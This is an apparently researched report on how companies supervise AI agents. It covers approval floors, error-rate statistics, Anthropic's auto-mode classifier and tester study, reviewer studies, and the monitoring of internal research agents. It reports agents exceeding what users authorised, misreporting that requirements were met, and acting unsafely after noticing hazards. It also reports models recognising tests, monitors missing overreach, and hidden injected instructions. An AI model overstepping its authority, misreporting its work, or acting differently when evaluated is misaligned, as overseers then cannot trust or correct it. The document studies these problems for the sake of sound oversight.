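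A 95% Wilson interval expresses this difference as a range. It contains every true rate within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, where the standard deviation for a true rate r and n cases is √(r(1 − r)/n). The interval is about 60% to 98% for 9 out of 10, and about 83% to 94% for 90 out of 100. The smaller record is compatible with a true rate above 95%, but also with an agent that needs correcting four times in ten. The larger record makes a true rate of 95% unlikely. An agent would need 73 unmodified approvals in a row to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%.

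For errors that cost money, a company usually cares about much lower rates, and may not have seen a single error yet. If the true error rate is q and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct actions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so q is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. After 300 operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Lonkar applies the exact version to financial documents and finds that supporting an error-rate ceiling of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 cases without an error. A single error raises the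 requirement to about 4,700 cases.

The expected-loss rule can supply the ceiling. With the attentive clerk, checking payments costs more than it saves once fewer than about 1 in 1,090 are wrong. Showing that the error rate is that low takes about 3,300 clean payments, which the wholesaler makes in seven weeks. With the inattentive clerk, the threshold is about 1 in 250, which takes about 740 clean payments, or 11 days. A worse reviewer makes promotion easier to justify because the company loses less by removing her check. The company could also replace her check with a better one.

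### Why some approvals should stay

Payments are frequent enough for the agent to build up a useful record, but changes of bank details are too rare. A company that makes ten changes a month would need 25 years to collect 3,000 cases, and the wholesaler, with five a month, would need 50. After a first year without errors, the wholesaler would have 60 cases, and the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 5%. The rate is probably much lower, but the wholesaler would be relying on a guess to protect payments worth £200,000.

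Even a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate is too high to justify dropping the £10 telephone call, which catches 90% of wrong changes. The call pays for itself unless fewer than about 1 change in 18,000 is wrong. To show that the error rate is that low, the wholesaler would need about 53,000 clean changes, which would take about 890 years.

Even those figures overstate the evidence that the agent is reliable, because most requests to change bank details are genuine. An agent that accepted every request would have a perfect record until the first forgery arrived. Its record should be judged by how many forgeries it has faced, and a small company might see one in several years.

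An approval floor is the set of action classes that always require a person's approval, even if every outcome in the agent's record has been good. Jarmak includes irreversible and far-reaching actions when their possible harm exceeds anything the record could justify.

A company could try to make up for the shortage of cases by testing the agent on 3,000 invented forgeries. This would be worth doing, since an agent that accepts crude forgeries in a test will accept them at work. But passing would show only that the agent can reject the kinds of forgery the staff thought of.

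Another fair objection is that nobody holds clerks to this standard. A clerk who has changed five suppliers' details a month for five years without a mistake has only 300 clean cases, so her error rate could be as high as 1%. But the floor depends on the same letter being unlikely to fool both her and the agent, not on her being more accurate, so she has to use evidence other than the letter. Rereading it adds little, but if she calls the supplier on a number that the company has held for years, the forger has to defeat a separate check.

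Some actions need a human check however good the agent's record is, but a company can change them so that a mistake costs less. If the wholesaler sends only £500 to a new account and holds the rest until the supplier confirms receiving it, a forged letter costs £500 instead of £200,000. A person still has to give approval, but now does so before the rest is released, when most of the money is at risk.

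### When a clean record stops counting

The 3/n bound assumes independent cases, but Lonkar warns against treating invoices that follow one supplier's template as separate trials. The wholesaler's 300 suppliers send about seven invoices each a month. If the agent reads a given layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time, 3,000 invoices amount to 300 trials, and the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 1%. The errors would also arrive together. For example, if a supplier moved the total to a different corner of the page, the agent could misread all seven of its invoices that month. An auditor who wants to find such errors should draw a few invoices from every supplier, since a random sample could come mostly from the suppliers that send the most invoices.

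The bound also assumes that the agent stays the same. Jarmak treats an agent's record as evidence about one combination of model, prompts and surrounding software, so changing any of them reopens the question of how much authority the agent should have. Lonkar applies the same reasoning to changes in the software that reads documents or the rules that check its output, and to new document layouts.

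This could make promotion hard to keep. If the model's supplier updates it every month, the wholesaler will never collect 3,000 payments under one version, because that takes six weeks. The wholesaler could ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, or rerun several thousand stored invoices whenever the version changes. In the meantime, it could lower the agent's permission level for that action class until a fresh sample of live payments turns out well. The agent need not requalify from scratch every time. A small change to a prompt's wording leaves more of the old evidence relevant than a new model does, although neither Jarmak nor Lonkar provides data on how much.

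Promotion also changes the conditions an agent works under. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks with a hidden hazard, such as an instruction to put everything that must stay cold into a fridge for chemicals when one item was a *Salmonella* culture. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of cases when they only said what a robot should do, and carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. One model went from 2% to 80%. The whole increase came from the three models whose weights are public, while the three closed models showed no measurable change. In 73% of the unsafe cases, across all the settings, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. The tasks were few and very different from bookkeeping, so the result doesn't predict what an accounts agent would do. But it is a good reason to start a new record when the agent moves from advising to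 acting, rather than carry over its approvals from the advise stage.

Test records are also weaker evidence because models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as the more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. It is less clear whether models act on this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews one study in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, in directions that varied between models, and another in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks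 significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The wholesaler should therefore give a thousand correct entries in a copied ledger less weight than a thousand live ones whose outcomes it has confirmed.

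## Controlled experiments on people who approve or review an agent's work

Whether a human check is worthwhile depends heavily on how many wrong actions the person catches, and few companies know that figure for their own staff. Researchers can measure it by planting an error and counting how many people stop it. In the largest experiment below, about one person in seven stopped the planted error.

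### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running most commands. In auto mode, an automatic check replaces the user's decision. Before making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through the prompts.

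The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

The testers refused 13.6% of these commands (the rate used earlier for the inattentive clerk), while the automatic check blocked 89%. The published figures also show how often both stopped the same command.

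| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the software would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. People caught about 5% of the commands that the software allowed. That estimate is based on only 116 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, but even at 11% a person would be a weak second check.

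Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, probably explains why the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, while the automatic check performed consistently. But the rate may also have fallen because the people who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the timing at random.

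Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, however, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have understood it. Others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for their own evidence. Automation bias can affect the first request as easily as the fiftieth. If the wholesaler's clerk behaved like these testers, sending her fewer requests would help, but she would still approve most of the bad ones.

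There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to her. Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and wanted to change its default setting. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A tester who recognised the danger but assumed that nothing in a practice environment could be harmed would count as a miss. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the result.

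The study also covered only one kind of error, dangerous commands, which anyone who understands them can spot in the text of the prompt. A payment of £14,500 instead of £1,450 looks normal until someone opens the invoice. The clerk has the invoice and her job is to compare the two, while the testers were answering prompts in the middle of other work. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing the danger rather than from general caution.

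### How the automatic check sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the software as it stood in March 2026. Some actions always go ahead, including reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, where the user can restore an earlier version. Users can add narrow exceptions. The check covers everything else, including most commands and any change outside the project. It compares an action's likely effect with what the user asked for.

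When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the software returns the decision to a person. At the wholesaler, a similar check would let the agent read invoices and draft ledger entries freely but would review each payment. The clerk would hear about a problem only if the agent was blocked repeatedly.

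A fast filter, set to err on the side of caution, flags doubtful actions. A slower step then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
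| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step therefore spares users 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but lets through about an additional tenth of all overreaching actions. That may be a reasonable trade for code, but a company whose agent handles money might prefer to use the filter alone. If the same rates applied to the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly payments, the filter alone would hold back about 170 good payments and the full check about 8. The clerk could review the 170 in an hour and a half at half a minute each, though she might not review them well.

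The 17% is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. Here a person has information that the software lacks. If the finance manager told the accounts agent to "sort out the overdue invoices", only she knows whether she meant it to pay them.

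Anthropic doesn't claim that the check can replace a careful reviewer. In March it wrote that for people who carefully approve every action by hand, switching to auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards. In August, after the tester study, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). This advice is compatible with the study because it concerns a few actions that deserve real attention, whereas the study compared the software with people who mostly clicked through. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too, but the published figures cover only Claude Code.

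The programmer Simon Willison responded on his weblog the day after the August announcement. He agreed that people get tired of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that hostile instructions hidden in documents or web pages no longer mislead the agent. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. At the wholesaler, an agent with no access to the bank can't send a wrong payment, even if the automatic check fails. This protection is stronger than any approval, but the company has to give it up for the work it most wants to hand over, because the agent needs access to do that work.

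### Errors in finished work that looks right

A person who reviews finished work has more time than one who answers a prompt, but the errors can be harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made automated tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the tests did not detect. The instructions included a warning that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

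One of these hidden errors was in code the agent wrote to add up a customer's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 tasks, so most of the 43 failures came from checking the wrong things. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they looked at it and did not realise what it meant.

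Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. The wholesaler therefore can't tell whether a bookkeeper's review worked by asking her how sure she is. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although finding and fixing an error also takes time.

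Knowledge of the work seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway.

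The share of participants who fixed the error ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the study doesn't give a single catch rate. A company that measures how well its bookkeeper spots duplicate invoices therefore learns little about how well she spots a missing credit note.

A similar problem arises when an agent looks things up and reports an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed this, but none of them went on to get the right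 answer.

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, but reasonable steps can still contain a wrong number. Anthropic's automatic check partly avoids this problem because Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the check evaluates an action. Anthropic found that the check missed more when it was given the agent's messages and tool results. The wholesaler could similarly have the clerk compare the payment with the invoice before she reads the agent's reasons for it.

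The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent claimed to have met, and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and 37 of 48 with the new display. They identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since a tick appeared even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. These results are only suggestive because there were so few participants, but they are a reason to measure a new approval screen by the errors people catch with it, since how much people like it or how confident they feel could be misleading.

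### What people understand of the work they hand over

An older experiment suggests that reviewers check code more carefully when they know AI wrote it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people, 24 of them students, to find and repair errors in code written by GitHub Copilot. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. That half fixed 57.7% of the errors, and the other half fixed 44.6%. In 2024, AI coding tools mostly suggested short pieces of code for a programmer to accept or change.

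Of the 14 people who were not told that an AI had written the code, 11 never realised it, even though one program gave lions feathers. The informed group searched more but reported a heavier mental workload. Most companies probably cannot gain this extra vigilance now by telling reviewers that an AI did the work, because anyone who reviews an agent's work already knows that. Both groups knew that their job was to find errors, but each left more than two-fifths of them in place.

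Agents also take over the work through which people learn what they are reviewing. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files, run code and fix its own errors. Twenty students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent had 40 minutes with each tool on tasks of the same type.

The students completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. The researchers had picked tasks that existing agents did not solve alone, so the students' guidance probably helped. This result is more encouraging than those of the approval studies, and the students had a more active role. They told the agent what was wrong and what to try next, whereas an approver can only accept or refuse.

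Fifty-five percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. One had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another said Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. The students rated the agent as more competent than a human programmer, yet on the whole they leaned towards staying with Copilot. Their willingness to delegate evidently depended on more than how well the agent performed, and several complained about a lack of control.

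The agent in that study dates from the spring of 2025 and was much weaker than current ones. A better agent would make fewer errors, but its user would probably also have less reason to inspect the work. At the wholesaler, the clerk who corrects draft entries at the advise stage learns which suppliers bill for delivery separately. A clerk who joins after the agent starts posting entries by itself may never learn this, and would then be less able to review its work if the company later lowered the agent's permission level.

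### Would people do better with escalated cases only?

Anthropic's testers saw one unmarked dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. The company did not test how well people judge actions when they see only those that software has already flagged as suspicious. There are several reasons to think they would do better.

One is that errors would be more common among the cases a person reviews, as in the earlier example of 40 escalated payments. If 10 of every 10,010 actions exceeded what the user authorised, a person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find something wrong in about one in six at the March rates, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed every action. She would therefore have less reason to expect the next request to be fine.

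A warning also shows the reviewer where to look. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified errors when a failed test and a comment pointed to them. The warning also seemed to make them more alert for a short time afterwards. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, the clerk should see suspicious payments in one batch rather than scattered among routine approvals.

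Escalation also creates a risk that the person deciding a case will release an action the software had stopped. If the testers had been given the final decision on the 937 blocked commands and had answered as they did in the study, they would have released 800 of them, and the share of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 89% to 13%. A warning would surely have made them more careful, but they would have had to refuse every blocked command to match the software alone. Claude Code limits this risk by sending most blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task.

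A person who handles escalated cases is therefore most useful for releasing harmless actions and determining what the user wanted. For the most dangerous cases, the company can require more than a click before releasing an action. For example, if the automatic check stops a change of bank details, the clerk should have to record whom she called and on what number.

The wholesaler could use Anthropic's method to measure how well its own clerk catches errors. It would create dummy payments with known errors, set the payment tool to reject them even if she approved them, and place some among her escalated cases and some among her routine approvals. About 30 in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 15% catch rate from a 50% one. The clerk should know about the tests, but not which payments are dummies.

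## Records of how deployed agents are supervised

The wholesaler can use dummy payments to measure how many errors its clerk catches among the actions she reviews, but not to predict whether she will still be reviewing those actions in six months. Usage records help with that because they show which checks people keep up outside experiments. Most of the records come from programmers, who took up agents first, and many come from the companies that sell the agents.

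### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 from two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions. In its public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software, it could see only individual tool calls, such as a file edit or a database query, and it took a random sample of 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

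At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between receiving an instruction and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

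Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves every edit rarely needs to interrupt the agent, because she can refuse the next edit. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong. At the wholesaler, the clerk would no longer approve each ledger entry, but would watch the entries appear and stop the agent if it started booking credit notes as invoices.

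This is plausible, but the records don't establish that experienced users watch closely. Anthropic acknowledges that they may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People who gave up after ten sessions are also missing from the experienced group. And since Anthropic reports interruptions for all sessions together, the users who switched approvals off may not be the ones who interrupt. Many interruptions aren't safety checks. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone.

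Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These questions help when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but an accounts agent that accepts a forged letter as genuine has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

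On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits on visible involvement, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But customers may have reviewed work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so people are likely to drop approvals first on long tasks, even if other tasks are safer.

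Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The company benefits commercially from fewer approval prompts, but the argument is reasonable for code, which people can test and review before they release it. It is weaker for payments, which happen too quickly for a person watching to stop. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, whereas a third of the actions the wholesaler's agent takes are payments.

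### How permission widens by habit

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it also published figures on how people had used the permission prompts. A user who tires of the prompts can click "don't ask again", write a rule that allows a whole family of commands, or switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

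Anthropic reports that these rules allowed any command for 5% of users and anything that runs through a programming language such as Python for 43%. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

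Many of these users probably never decided to give the agent such wide authority. They wanted to run one script and get on with their work, but the permission stayed in force afterwards. Suppose the accounts agent asks the clerk to approve a £90 invoice for stationery, and she ticks "don't ask again for this supplier". The following spring the supplier mistypes an invoice as £9,000, and the agent pays it. The finance manager's list of checks still includes human approval of every payment. She would discover that this check no longer happens only if somebody compared the list with the agent's settings.

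Other users certainly did decide to switch the prompts off. A programmer who works on a disposable copy of a project has little to lose by doing so, and the records don't distinguish her from someone who did it on a live system. The wholesaler could make the distinction in advance by giving each "don't ask again" a maximum amount and an expiry date, and by letting only the finance manager create a rule that covers a whole class of actions. Auto mode has a similar partial remedy. It ignores rules broad enough to permit any command, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

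Too many approval requests can lead people to bypass checks. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue from the prompts was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks altogether. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with fewer working checks than one that requires it only for payments and bank details.

### Why people reject more plans than actions

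Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them.

The contrast with plans seems more informative, but it could arise because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions, whether she sees them singly or in a plan. If her objections are independent, she will object to at least one decision in about 39% of plans that contain 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). These rates would match both of Anthropic's figures even if she read plans no more carefully than prompts. She might also reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

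Even so, a minute spent reviewing a plan is much more likely to change what the agent does than a minute spent on permission prompts. About two in five plan reviews end in rejection, compared with one in 33 permission prompts. At the wholesaler, the finance manager can use a plan to remove disputed invoices from a payment run. She still needs to see the amounts and account numbers later, because the plan doesn't contain them.

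Some customers have also shifted their checking to finished work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting for him. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto verifies every step by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the product, so they aren't a representative sample, but they show that people who like automatic checks may still approve actions themselves where a mistake would reach someone else or be hard to undo.

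### Did the automatic check reduce serious harm?

Anthropic also compared real sessions, which it collected in May and June 2026 from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

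Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. This could mean that the automatic check more than halves serious harm, but there are three reasons why it might not.

First, users chose their own mode. The Gusto engineer goes back to manual approval when a mistake could be catastrophic, as Anthropic recommends. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they contain more dangerous work.

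Second, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have been found in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The true flagging rates could equally make auto mode look even better.

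Third, a model did the grading and had to judge what each user had wanted, and the two modes may leave different evidence of that. A user in manual mode who reads a risky command, wants it and clicks yes has approved it without asking for it in words. In auto mode, the software may block the same command and the agent may then ask the user directly, so the record contains an explicit request. A grader could count the command as unrequested harm in the first case and as requested in the second. Anthropic doesn't say how often people checked the model's grades or give the session counts needed to calculate a margin of error.

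The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids the first two problems, because people and software judged the same commands, but it measured responses to a planted command rather than actual damage. Both results favour the automatic check and come from the company that sells it. The wholesaler could run a fairer comparison on ledger entries, where errors do little harm. A coin toss each morning would decide whether the clerk or the software approves that day's entries, and an auditor would later grade a sample without knowing which had approved them.

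### When agents produce more than people can review

Agents can produce more finished work than people have time to review. Anthropic reports that users at team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run record. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by then, up from almost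 none.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. If the percentages in the table apply to those totals, people reviewed about 211 of the 310, up from 89 of the 100, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

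Much of the extra human review also left no written feedback. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and have nothing to add, so this doesn't prove that reviewers stopped looking. But the company would have missed this shift if it had counted only completed reviews.

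The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the review that controls merging has become more lenient, and a change is reversed only after someone notices the fault. The data also do not cover outages or code that had become harder to maintain.

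It is unclear how much of this outcome anyone chose. Late in the period, the company deliberately began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. But the target counted merged pull requests, so managers could not have seen from it that written human comments were becoming rarer. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, deciding beforehand which changes can go ahead without a person, and tracking which code people no longer read. At the wholesaler, the equivalent would be to report each month how many ledger entries the agent had posted and how many no one had looked at.

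This was a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. Public code gives a more mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. From early 2024 onward, people other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when the calculation was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Colleagues were therefore already reviewing these people's work less often than others' before agents were in use.

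*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects close without any explicit review. Those from contributors who don't own the code they are changing get through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, although such contributors wait longer when they write pull requests without AI. A company would normally want to review their AI-assisted work more closely than core members', since someone who doesn't know the code is less able to notice what the agent got wrong.

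### What people still do in AI research

AI companies give agents some of the most open-ended work, and two of them have published their own measurements of what their staff still do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated classifier estimated how long tasks that researchers had given to agents would have taken a person. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

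The agents might have succeeded without help in some of those cases, since a researcher may step in because she has changed her mind or wants to speed things up. The figure also leaves out failed tasks and tasks with uncertain outcomes. But it suggests that people were steering the agents during the work, as well as setting the task and judging the result. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

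OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction, while troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments had grown noticeably. According to the company, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Even if each researcher had spent the whole day watching one agent, about two-thirds of the agents' work would have gone unwatched.

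Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5.

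The index doesn't show how much checking "supervises" involves. It could mean reading every experiment or glancing at a summary. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which might not capture checks that a supervisor never wrote about. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

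In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and software examined every action before it ran. Mint reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week go to people.

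Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore examine about one in every one or two million through this route. They can study 50 cases properly, which the testers clicking through prompts could not do. But the arrangement depends on the software choosing the right 50, and a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

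Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help to tell these apart only for common problems. Even if 300 sampled transcripts were all clean, there could still be half a million or more harmful ones a week, by the 3/n rule. To find out whether the monitor catches rare and serious actions, Anthropic would have to plant some, as the wholesaler would plant dummy payments.

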